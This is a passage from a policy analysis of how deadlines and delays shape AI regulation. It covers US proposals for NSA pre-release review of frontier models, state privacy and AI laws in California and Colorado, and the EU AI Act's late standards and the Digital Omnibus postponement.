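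Neither study shows that the deadlines did more harm than good. Patients also got useful drugs sooner, and that benefit could outweigh the harm from a few more withdrawals. The fees and deadlines were introduced together, so it is hard to tell how much of any increase in speed came from the deadlines and how much from the extra reviewers the fees paid for.

### Thirty days to review a model

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set a time limit on government testing of frontier models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The Treasury, working with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, would set the capability level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The agencies would then design a voluntary framework for developers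 to give the government up to 30 days of early access to such a model.

The government gets its 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14.

The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Developers can decline to take part, and participants can go ahead after 30 days even if the tests are unfinished. Representative Josh Gottheimer complained that this voluntary approach "lacks real teeth" in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026).

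The order may still matter, because if Congress later made reviews compulsory, the government would already have tests and some practice in using them. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but emphasises the classified benchmarks, which the NSA will administer, and the review period before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider whether to allow for the 30 days in their release schedules.

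Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026 to make reviews compulsory. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to supply information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

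The NSA would have 30 days for each review and could take another 30. The proposal allowed only one extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, which covered it when Gottheimer announced it in September. The developer could generally release the model only after following the NSA's recommendations, but could release it anyway if the government missed the deadline.

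Sixty days is short compared with an FDA drug review, which doesn't include the time the company spends on clinical trials beforehand. But it is a long wait for an AI developer, because a model that was the best in the world when submitted could be second best by the time it reached customers.

### Who gains when the reviewers are slow

The fallback rule decides who wants the government to be late:

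| Law or proposal | What happens if the government is late | Who may gain from the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 hazardous-waste law | Some disposal methods become illegal | Companies that use other methods |
| 1990 food-labelling law | The draft rule becomes final | Anyone who prefers the draft |
| Drug reviews | The drug stays off the market | Makers of competing drugs |
| June 2026 executive order | The developer can go ahead | The developer |
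| American AI Security Act | The developer can release the model | The developer |
| Prohibition by default | The model stays off the market | Developers of competing models |

Under the American AI Security Act, a developer would have little reason to help the NSA finish within 30 days. The developer could slow the NSA by sending thousands of pages of documents or taking a week to answer each question. Congress could limit these delays by starting the 30 days only when the developer had supplied everything the law requires, and pausing them while the NSA waited for answers. The NSA might then ask unnecessary questions to gain time, so the bill would also need to limit what it could ask.

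A government that disliked the reviews could also make them ineffective without repealing the law, by leaving the NSA short of staff. Even a fairly well-staffed team would miss many deadlines. In the earlier queue example, where reviews take 50 days on average including the wait, about 30% would take longer than 60 days. If the team worked a fifth faster, that would fall to 9%.

The NSA's reviewers would probably behave differently from the FDA's as a deadline approached. An FDA reviewer who runs out of time can leave the drug off the market, at some risk to the agency's record, but an NSA reviewer would lose any influence over the release. The NSA reviewer would therefore have reason to send the developer some recommendations on the last day, even standard ones that had little to do with the model. If the FDA's experience is a guide, many recommendations would come just before the deadline,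 and these would be less reliable than earlier ones.

Bills have also proposed prohibition by default. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, would ban the deployment of an advanced AI system unless its developer complied with a new evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. If it missed that deadline, developers might have no lawful way to deploy a new system because there would be no programme to comply with, although a court might refuse to read the ban so harshly. An earlier bill, now lapsed, would have created a federal review office and banned the deployment of risky models, according to a summary in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, 2024).

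### Release by default

The main argument for release by default is that the government should have to give a reason for keeping a product off the market, and a backlog is not evidence that a model is dangerous. Under prohibition by default, an official could block a model indefinitely without making a decision the developer could challenge, and courts are slow to order agencies to act. General Motors waited more than two years for an answer on its self-driving car without getting one.

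Officials also have more incentive to block a model than to allow it. They can expect a congressional hearing if they allow a model that later helps someone attack a hospital, but few people will ever know if they hold back one that would have helped the hospital find the weakness first. Release by default corrects some of this bias, because the developer can release the model if officials don't act by the deadline.

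A developer can keep using a model that it is barred from releasing. A ban on release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, in which most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. A long ban could also widen the gap between what developers can do with their models and what everyone else can do, including the people who defend computer networks.

### Prohibition by default

Supporters of prohibition can answer that the most important reviews are also the most likely to run late. Testers can finish quickly if they find nothing worrying in a model, but they need more time to judge how serious the danger is if they find signs that it can help design a weapon. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer could release that model on day 61 because it had been too hard to assess in time.

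Prohibition also gives developers a reason to want a capable reviewer. Drug companies accepted user fees partly because slow reviews kept their products off the market. An AI developer that could sell its models whether or not the NSA had finished reviewing them would have little reason to pay for more reviewers, and might lobby against them. Under prohibition, the same developer would want the NSA to have enough staff and computing power, and would answer its questions quickly.

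Prohibiting a model until its overdue review is finished is harder to defend the longer the review will take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each month of waiting deprives the public of 1 unit of benefit, and that releasing the model now would do 100 units of harm if it has a danger that only the finished review would reveal. If the review needs one more month, waiting is better when the chance of such a danger is above 1%. If a long queue means the review needs ten more months, the chance has to be above 10%.

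The reason for the delay also matters. If the NSA has not started reviewing a model, that model is about as likely to be dangerous as any other. It is much more likely to be dangerous if the NSA has spent 60 days on it and asked for more time because of a troubling result. A law could permit release when the NSA had simply run out of time, but require a further wait when it could show a court or a senior official specific evidence of danger.

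The risk of release by default also depends heavily on whether the developer could withdraw the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it or add safeguards the next day, though it can't undo what people have already done with it. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. Release by default is therefore a reasonable risk for a model the company runs itself, but a much worse one for a model whose weights will be published. For models in between, the law could allow release only to vetted customers until the review is complete.

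The 60-day limit in the American AI Security Act applies only to the NSA's part of the work. The Commerce Department would first have to write regulations for the models the law covers. If that took as long as the average rulemaking, developers could release many new models before the NSA's first compulsory review.

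## When legislatures respond to a slow regulator

A legislature can intervene when it thinks a regulator is taking too long over a technical rule, but often it doesn't. When it does, it may help the firms waiting for the rule without speeding it up.

### The possible responses

Some responses need much more agreement among legislators than others, and only some of them shorten the delay:

| Response | Who has to agree | Effect on the delay |
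|---|---|---|
| Hearings and letters | A committee chair or a few members | Officials may hurry, though preparing answers takes staff time |
| More money | A majority, usually in the yearly budget | Helps after months of hiring, if the regulator was short of staff |
| A new deadline | A majority | Shortens the delay if the regulator had other priorities or was stalling |
| Writing the rule into statute | A majority that agrees on its content | Ends the delay, but only the legislature can update the rule |
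| Postponing the duties | A majority that agrees on a date | None, or makes it longer |
| Withdrawing the power | A majority | Ends the wait, perhaps without any rule |
| Doing nothing | Nobody | None |

Postponing firms' duties mainly protects the firms, by giving them more time to comply. It removes the approaching date that gave the regulator a reason to hurry. The EU postponed its duties on high-risk AI systems when the standards for them were late. Setting a new deadline for the regulator can also reduce the pressure on it, if the legislature only replaces the missed date with a later one.

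Doing nothing is sometimes deliberate. Legislators who dislike a rule, or who delegated it to avoid blame, may be glad that it hasn't appeared.

### When a response becomes likely

Legislators are likely to act on a delay if all of these conditions hold:

1. They learn of the delay.
2. Someone organised suffers from it.
3. Acting costs them less than waiting.
4. A majority agrees on what to do instead.

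In a 1984 article, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways legislators learn about problems in agencies. Legislators can inspect samples of an agency's work, like police on patrol. Or they can make it easy for citizens and interest groups to complain, and wait for someone to sound the alarm, as a fire department does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers alarms, because patrols waste time on decisions that bother nobody, while a legislator who answers an alarm earns the gratitude of whoever raised it.

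Outside complaints are a poor way for legislatures to learn that an agency is slow. An agency that proposes a rule publishes a notice, and anyone the rule would hurt can object. But an agency publishes nothing when it fails to propose a rule, so somebody has to know that the rule is due and care enough to complain. A missed statutory deadline can prompt a complaint, but New York's AI office, DIGIT, has no deadline for making rules.

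Legislators are most likely to hear about a delay from an organised group that suffers from it. A developer that needs guidance before it can release a model will notice every month of delay and can pay lobbyists to complain. Most people who might one day be harmed by a badly tested model don't know that a testing rule is missing. Campaign groups can complain for them, as Public Citizen did about chromium, but these groups have to choose among many causes.

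Legislators who know about a delay may still decide that it doesn't justify a new law. They can write to the regulator in an afternoon, while a bill can take months, and once they reopen a statute, its opponents can try to weaken the rest of it. Supporters of an AI safety law might therefore put up with a slow regulator. They have more reason to act if voters are about to blame them for the delay, or if a duty that firms can't yet meet is about to begin.

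### Gridlock can protect a slow regulator

Legislators may all be unhappy with a regulator's delay and still fail to agree on a remedy. Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, explain why such a legislature would delegate in the first place. In their model, legislators' views lie along a line, and a bill passes only if pivotal legislators on the left and the right both accept it. The US Senate's rules, under which most bills need 60 of 100 votes, create pivotal legislators of this kind. The effect of a policy also changes over time:

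outcome = policy + shift in the world

Suppose the line measures how strictly a rule restrains AI developers. In one of Callander and Krehbiel's examples, the left pivot wants an outcome of 0, the right pivot wants 2 and the current policy produces 1.5. Later, events shift the outcome by 0.5 in either direction, with equal probability. If the legislature has kept the decision for itself, the outcome becomes 1 or 2. Nobody can correct it, because the right pivot blocks any change from 2, which is exactly what it wants, and the left pivot blocks a return from 1 to 1.5.

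All the legislators dislike this uncertainty, so they can agree to let an agency adjust the policy as the world changes, provided that the agency's preferred outcome is between about 1.39 and 1.54. Neither side can easily take the power back afterwards, because that would require a bill both pivots accept, the same requirement that kept the legislature from adapting the policy itself.

The agency in this model always adjusts immediately, but a small extension shows what could happen with a slow one. Suppose an agency that wants an outcome of 1.4 sets its policy to produce that outcome and then never updates it. After the shift, the outcome is either 1.9 or 0.9. At 1.9 the right pivot is better off than before and blocks a correction, and at 0.9 the left pivot does the same, so gridlock keeps the agency's outdated policy in place either way.

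If a larger shift of 1 pushed the outcome to 2.4, even the right pivot would find the rule too strict and would accept any outcome between 1.6 and 2.4, so the legislature could act. On this reasoning, legislators override a slow regulator only when the delay has shifted the outcome so far that even those who benefited from it want a change. Hearings and letters don't need the pivots' consent, so they should be much more common than new laws.

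In the model, legislators also limit the agency they delegate to. The median legislator usually attaches conditions that pull outcomes towards her own view, even though they stop the agency from adapting fully and increase uncertainty for everyone. A regulator may therefore fail to keep up with AI because the statute restricts it, even if its staff work quickly.

Agreement on speed seems easier when one party controls the government. *A Race for the Regs* examines laws from 1995 to 2014 and rulemakings from 1997 to 2014. Agencies finished rules faster under unified government, and statutory deadlines increased the difference. But most of the deadlines in the study came with new delegations of authority, so it doesn't show how legislators respond once a rule is late.

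### Which delays should get the fastest response

These conditions imply that legislatures will respond faster when a regulator's delay threatens firms with a fixed duty than when it leaves the public without a rule.

Suppose a law requires developers to pass a safety test from 1 January, but by the previous October the regulator still hasn't specified the test. Every developer knows about the problem, can estimate what it will cost and has lawyers who can complain about it. Legislators can solve it by postponing the deadline, which is much easier to agree on than the content of a test.

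If the duty begins only when the regulator specifies the test, developers lose little from the delay and may welcome it. The people the test would protect are scattered, and most will never know whether it would have helped them. Legislators who want to help them have to design the test themselves or find a way to hurry the regulator.

A legislature that wants to hear about delays could set a fixed date for firms' duties to begin. But firms will probably ask to postpone that date, and a postponement won't produce the regulator's overdue rule.

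### California's late privacy rules

California's privacy regulator is a test of this prediction, because it missed a deadline for rules on automated decisions by more than three years. In November 2020 the state's voters approved Proposition 24, which created the California Privacy Protection Agency. The agency had until 1 July 2022 to adopt final rules in 15 areas, including automated decision-making technology, such as software that helps companies choose whom to hire. It could enforce the new law from 1 July 2023.

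Justice Duarte recounts the first part of the history in *California Privacy Protection Agency v. Superior Court of Sacramento County* (2024). The later dates come mainly from the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT), and Insurance*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2022 | The deadline passed with no final rules |
| 10 February 2023 | The agency asked for early comments on automated decisions |
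| 29 March 2023 | The state approved rules in 12 of the 15 areas, without automated decisions |
| 30 March 2023 | The California Chamber of Commerce sued |
| June 2023 | A trial court delayed enforcement of each new rule for a year |
| 9 February 2024 | An appeals court reversed that decision |
| 22 November 2024 | The agency formally proposed rules on automated decisions |
| 19 February 2025 | Eighteen legislators asked for a redraft |
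| 23 April 2025 | Governor Newsom asked the agency to scale the rules back |
| 9 May 2025 | The agency published a narrower version |
| 22 September 2025 | The state approved the rules |

The rules on automated decisions were almost 39 months late. Nearly 29 of those months passed before the California Privacy Protection Agency formally proposed the rules, and the formal procedure then took only ten. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). That is four and a half years after the rules were originally due.

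In its lawsuit, the Chamber asked the court to make the agency finish the three missing sets of rules promptly, and to pause enforcement of the whole law until a year after the agency had finished all the rules. The trial court granted part of the pause but did not order the agency to write the missing rules.

The appeals court agreed that the agency had broken a clear duty by missing the deadline. But it found nothing in the law that linked the start of enforcement to the completion of the rules. The Chamber argued that the year between the rules deadline and the start of enforcement showed that voters wanted businesses to have a year to prepare. Duarte replied that the year might equally have been for the new agency to hire staff and set up its procedures. She also noted that the Chamber had not explained why it waited nine months after the missed deadline to sue.

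Drafters of AI laws can avoid this dispute by stating what happens to the duties that depend on a rule if the rule is late. After the ruling, the law firm Foley & Lardner warned in *California state appeals court restores California Privacy Protection Agency's power to enforce* that businesses might have much less than a year to comply with later rules. The agency eventually gave them more than a year to comply with its rules on automated decisions.

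### What California's politicians complained about

In February 2025, when the agency's rules were more than two and a half years late, legislators sent it a letter that did not mention the delay. *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), written on the California Legislature's letterhead, argues that the agency had no authority to regulate AI and objects to the expected costs, including $3.5 billion in the first year and 98,000 initial job losses. The legislators wanted the agency to redraft all the regulations, which would have delayed them further.

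Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency’s AI Rule* (2025) reports that Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, the letter's lead signer, said the Chamber of Commerce had drafted it. The Chamber declined to say whether it was involved. If Irwin is right, the group that sued the agency in 2023 for being late asked it two years later to start again. Both the lawsuit and the letter could serve the Chamber's members, who gain from clear rules only if they can afford to follow them.

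Newsom made a similar complaint about cost in his letter, which Fisher Phillips dates to 23 April. KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side* reports that he told the agency it could meet its obligations "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". One board member also feared that industry lawsuits would overwhelm the agency's small staff with paperwork. The agency then limited the rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, according to Mondaq.

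Consumers and workers had organised supporters too. In EPIC's *CCPA Open Letter* (2025), privacy and labour groups urged the agency to continue and said the legislators had misunderstood its legal authority. In a separate comment, a coalition said it had spent two years analysing drafts and gathering evidence with limited resources. According to EPIC, the agency adopted none of the coalition's recommendations from that January. The groups were organised, but their opponents had more money and the governor's support.

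The Legislature has expanded the agency's powers since voters created it, the Daily Journal reports, even though the agency has been slow.

The prediction fits the rules on automated decisions well. The public went without them for three years, and politicians intervened only when the rules were about to impose costs on businesses. The prediction fits the first 12 sets of rules less well, because those rules were late and the Legislature still didn't postpone the fixed enforcement date that businesses faced. Businesses may have found it easier to sue than to get a bill passed. Proposition 24 also allows the Legislature to amend it only in ways that further its purpose, which would have made a postponement harder to defend.

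California's Legislature passed the state's original privacy law in June 2018, to apply from 1 January 2020. The attorney general's rules were due the same day, so businesses would have had no time to study them. Within three months the Legislature had given the attorney general until July 2020 to make the rules. It also barred him from enforcing the law until July 2020 or six months after he published the final rules, whichever came first. This meant that late rules could not put off enforcement indefinitely. The state approved the rules in August 2020, so enforcement could begin shortly before businesses had the final version.

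### Colorado's postponement

In May 2024 Colorado passed an AI law that covers systems used for important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. It requires developers, and the businesses that use their systems, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026.

Colorado's attorney general had not missed a deadline when legislators gave firms relief from the state's AI law. The law said that he "may" make rules, and firms' duties didn't depend on them. Businesses complained about vague terms, and early rules might have reassured some of them, but they objected mainly to the duties themselves. Governor Jared Polis had already asked legislators to revise the law when he signed it.

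Colorado shows why postponement is attractive. Legislators tried to rewrite the law in the spring of 2025 and again in August, when negotiators could not agree on how to divide liability between developers and the businesses that use their systems, but could still agree on a later date. The same could happen when a technical rule is late, because people who want completely different tests can all vote for a five-month delay.

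### Delays that hurt the public and still drew a response

Congress has sometimes acted for the public against a slow regulator, as it did with the 1984 hammer provisions on hazardous waste. It acted then because the public's complaint had become a prominent political issue, not because firms needed a duty postponed until the regulator explained it.

The controversy over AI chip exports in 2026 was similar. Congress had long ago left most decisions about which technologies need an export licence to the Commerce Department. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was accused of helping to supply restricted Nvidia chips to China. Commerce agents spent months investigating it before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Lau and colleagues report that members of Congress later criticised the Commerce Secretary for not acting against the company sooner.

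The New York Times published an article on Megaspeed's links to Nvidia on 29 October 2026. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. House Democrats opened an investigation, and leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would move that decision from the regulator to Congress.

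The department acted within a month of the article, before Congress had passed anything. No firm had been waiting for the rule, and Nvidia stood to lose sales from it. The press had warned about the problem, and legislators already had several bills they could revise. But they were also angry that the administration had decided to allow some chip sales to China, so the department's slowness was only part of their complaint.

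Scandals are therefore an exception to the prediction. Legislators can respond quickly to a delay that harms the public if the press covers it widely and they have a remedy ready. Otherwise, they will probably turn to the firms' complaints first. A handful of cases can't show how strong this tendency is, especially since people are more likely to write about delays that caused a fight.

### Congress after the 2026 elections

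Congress has not told any agency to write binding technical rules on how to test frontier models, and CAISI, the federal testing center, has no power to make them. Congress therefore has no late federal testing rule to respond to. People may fairly criticise it for not delegating the decision, but not for ignoring a slow regulator.

Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' new majorities at no fewer than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House to override a veto by President Trump. These Republicans are the pivotal legislators in Callander and Krehbiel's sense, and their views on AI may matter more than the median Democrat's.

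Voters have given legislators reasons to act. In one exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But legislators can't learn how to test a model from voters' concern about a data centre's electricity use. The firm expects some openings for bipartisan legislation but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

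Hearings are much easier, since a committee chair can call one without Republican votes. Incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, chip exports and federal agencies' use of AI. They are less keen on a single committee for AI, and some have lobbied against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. A new cross-party group of more than two dozen House members plans to quickly establish the causes of AI incidents and brief Congress on them. That could help legislators notice a problem even if no company or campaign group has complained.

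Several proposals would create the kind of delegation that Congress has so far avoided. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead a process for testing and verifying models. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. Under their bill, each month that Congress or the president took to set up the agency would hurt developers, so the complaints about slowness would come from wealthy companies.

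### Asking a judge instead of writing a rule

Other proposals focus on who can stop a dangerous model. A regulator with this power can act on one model without first writing a general rule. A draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would give the final decision to a judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Main condition |
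|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The system causes certain catastrophic incidents |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of very serious harm |

Under Anthropic's draft, the risk would have to be that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review them regularly and report any imminent risk of these kinds within 72 hours. The bill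 would override some state laws on the same subjects.

This approach avoids some of the delay in rulemaking. Congress would set the standard for stopping a model in the statute, and a judge would apply it to the evidence about a particular model. Commerce wouldn't have to predict which tests would still be useful in 18 months or take public comments before going to court. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within days in an emergency. The limits on damage and casualties would also become outdated more slowly than a compute threshold, because they are based on harm rather than technology.

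The standard is demanding, however. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the leading developers had recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. An incident that did little damage could still reveal a risk of much greater harm, but Commerce would have to convince a judge of that, probably while the developer's experts argued the opposite. If a new kind of danger fell outside the three listed causes, only Congress could add it.

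The FRONTIER Act's emergency order would probably be faster, since the Secretary could issue it without asking a judge first. It would also expressly cover models that a developer uses only internally. Requiring a judge's approval would give developers more protection against a mistaken or politically motivated order, which matters when a suspension could cost a company billions of dollars. Anthropic would be one of the companies with the most to gain from that protection.

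Anthropic's draft would still need a capable regulator. Commerce would have to register the evaluators, understand their reports and recognise a dangerous model in time to go to court. It might also decide not to go to court, and since *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985, federal courts have generally refused to review an agency's decision not to enforce. Unless the bill required Commerce to act, someone who thought the department was ignoring a dangerous model would probably have to persuade Congress to pressure the department.

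## The European Union's late standards and late code of practice

The EU's legislature postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk AI systems by at least a year because the standards that explain them were not ready. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, although the code of practice that explains them was also late. Both delays happened under the same statute and the same Commission, so the difference has fewer possible explanations than a difference between countries would.

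High-risk systems include those used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, assessing credit or helping the police. They also include AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, if the AI is the product itself or keeps it safe. Developers must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. The Act states these in general terms, and harmonised standards are supposed to turn them into specifications an engineer can check.

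### What came late, and by how much

| Document | Who had to produce it | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards for high-risk systems | European standards bodies | April 2025, then August 2025 | First one published in October 2026, the rest unfinished |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | European Commission | 2 February 2026 | Still a draft on 20 November 2026 |
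| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Independent experts, convened by the AI Office | 2 May 2025 | Published on 10 July 2025 |

*AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), by the European Parliament's research service, traces the history of the standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies. After the bodies missed the April 2025 deadline, the Commission updated its request in June and gave them until August, which they also missed. The first standard, on how a company should manage the quality of its AI systems, appeared 18 months after the original deadline. If the legislature had not postponed the duties on listed uses, they would have been in force for two months by then.

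The legislators who postponed the duties noted this delay but did not explain it. It may have happened partly because the Commission asked for the standards so early. The final text of the AI Act appeared in July 2024, so the committees spent 14 of the 23 months before the first deadline drafting standards for a law that could still change. The extension to August 2025 gave them about two more months, which would have been enough only if they had nearly finished.

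The Commission, not the standards bodies, was responsible for the guidelines on classification, and they were more than nine months late by 20 November. Legal 500 reported on that date that the Commission had consulted on a draft until July but had not adopted a final version. Workload may be the reason. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the Act, lists 12 sets of guidelines that the Commission was preparing, including those on classification. But a company has little use for most of the others until it knows whether its system is high-risk.

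It isn't always obvious whether a system is high-risk under the Act. Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications before a recruiter reads them. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but never those that profile people. Under the draft guidelines, the recruiter's involvement would not by itself take the software out of the high-risk category. Terms of use that forbid high-risk uses would not do so either if the company's marketing promoted those uses. Without the guidelines, the company could reasonably have guessed wrong on either point.

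The code of practice was only 69 days late, but it came out 23 days before the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Developers could safely rely on it only once the Commission had found it adequate, which the Commission did on 1 August, the day before the duties began.

### What a firm loses without a standard

The law presumes that a company complies if it follows a harmonised standard, so a regulator that disagrees must show why following the standard wasn't enough. Developers who follow the code of practice get no such presumption. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models and had pointed developers to the code instead.

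Late standards can also take away a company's right to certify its own product. Some EU product laws give manufacturers this right if they have followed harmonised standards. Under the AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps this right only if it has also applied standards or equivalent specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for such systems. Otherwise, an outside body must assess the product, and governments were late in approving those bodies. A company with a safe product could therefore be unable to sell it lawfully on time.

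Developers of general-purpose models don't need a certificate, and they answer to the Commission rather than to national authorities. They could comply without the code, but they would be less certain about what the Commission would accept.

### The powers the Commission already had

The Act gave the Commission ways to step in when others were late. Under Article 41, it may write common specifications, which give firms the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. It may do so if the standards bodies miss the deadline in its request, as they did twice, but only if no standard in the Official Journal covers the requirement and none is expected within a reasonable period. A committee that always expects to finish within a few months can therefore keep the Commission from taking over. Under the Act's recitals, which set out the legislators' reasons, common specifications are also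 an exceptional fallback, and the Commission should consider whether technical complexity caused the delay.

The Commission had no common specifications by July 2026, when the legislature listed them as late. It might not have been much faster than the standards bodies, because many of the people who know how to write such specifications already sit on the standards committees, and representatives of the member states would have had to approve the result. Once a standard arrived, the Commission would have had to withdraw its own version, so some firms might have had to adapt twice.

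The Commission had a separate power to adopt common rules in place of the code of practice if the experts could not finish the code by 2 August 2025 or the AI Office found it inadequate. It never needed to use this power. The threat may have helped, since the code is voluntary and common rules would have bound every developer. But developers probably doubted that the Commission could write and pass its own rules within a few weeks if the experts failed.

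Both powers are discretionary, and neither takes effect automatically, unlike the American hammer provisions. The EU legislature could have copied the milder American fallback of 1990, under which draft food-labelling rules became final if the agency was late. If the latest public draft of each standard had given a presumption of conformity from August 2025, firms would have had a year to work with it. The drafts might have been poor, and companies on the committees might have stalled to keep an early version they liked, but firms would have had something to follow.

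### How the legislature moved the dates

The Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025, about seven months after the standards bodies missed their first deadline and less than nine months before the duties on listed uses were due to start. The European Parliament (2026) adopted amendments on 26 March, its negotiators reached a deal with the Council in May, and it approved the final text on 16 June. The Council approved it on 29 June. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), six days before the duties would have started under the old timetable.

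Some governments had expected this. In comments to the Council of the EU, Finland objected to adding matters such as new prohibited practices because they would push adoption closer to August, and it wanted firms to have notice well before then. The final law includes new bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Those bans had broad appeal, but a bill that changed only the dates would probably have passed sooner, sparing firms months of preparing for a deadline that might not apply.

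The duties on listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those on regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* names late standards as the main reason for the first delay, of 16 months. In the recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators blame the "delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance". They also say that member states were late to name the authorities that would enforce the rules, and that the likely rise in costs "does not justify maintaining their initial date of application".

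The postponement did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which stayed in force, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on time. Developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video did get more time to meet a separate duty to mark that output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The Commission had proposed six extra months for systems already on the market, and the legislature allowed four.

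The legislature also kept the Commission's own deadline, which had already passed. The Omnibus gives firms more time by postponing the chapter sections on high-risk systems "with the exception of Article 6(5)", the paragraph that requires the Commission to issue the classification guidelines. The Commission is therefore still in breach of the original deadline.

The Omnibus also requires the Commission to publish guidance by 1 August 2027 on how the AI Act fits with product laws, and a template for monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties on listed uses begin. The Commission must also ask the standards bodies, "without undue delay", for further standards that cover the AI Act and product laws together. These are supposed to build on the AI standards that the committees haven't finished. The law provides no fallback if any of this is late. It requires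 that the AI Office receive adequate resources but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget.

### A condition or a date

The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties begin after it decided that enough standards, common specifications or guidelines were available to help firms. Duties on listed uses would begin six months after that decision, and duties on regulated products 12 months after it. If the decision never came, the duties would begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

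The Council and Parliament both rejected this mechanism, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and chose fixed dates. They took the last possible dates from the Commission's proposal and made them the only ones. The change therefore matters only if the supporting documents are ready early, as the dates for listed uses show:

| Commission confirms that support is ready | Start under the proposal | Start under the final law | Notice under the proposal | Notice under the final law |
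|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2027 | 2 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 2 June 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 October 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 months | 2 months |
| Never | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | None | None |

The conditional version could have protected the public up to several months sooner, but only if the Commission had confirmed readiness before June 2027. With one standard published by October 2026, that was possible but far from certain. For firms, the fixed date is never earlier than the conditional one, and they can plan for it years ahead. Neither version protects firms if the standards are very late. Only a condition with no final date would do that, but then anyone able to delay the standards could delay the law indefinitely.

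The two designs also give different incentives to the companies that the Act will regulate, which send experts to the committees that write the standards. Under the conditional version, a company that disliked the duties would have had a reason to raise objections in committee, since each month of delay could postpone its obligations by a month, up to the final date. With a fixed date, the company faces the duties whatever the committee does, so it will probably want a usable standard as soon as possible.

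The Commission's own proposal would have put it in a difficult position, because it would have decided when the duties began. It could have declared its own guidelines sufficient and started the duties before any standards existed. It could also have waited, since industry would complain about a decision that came too soon, while few people would complain about a late one. The fixed date removes this choice. If the supporting documents are late again, the delay will be visible to everyone, though firms will be hurt more than the Commission.

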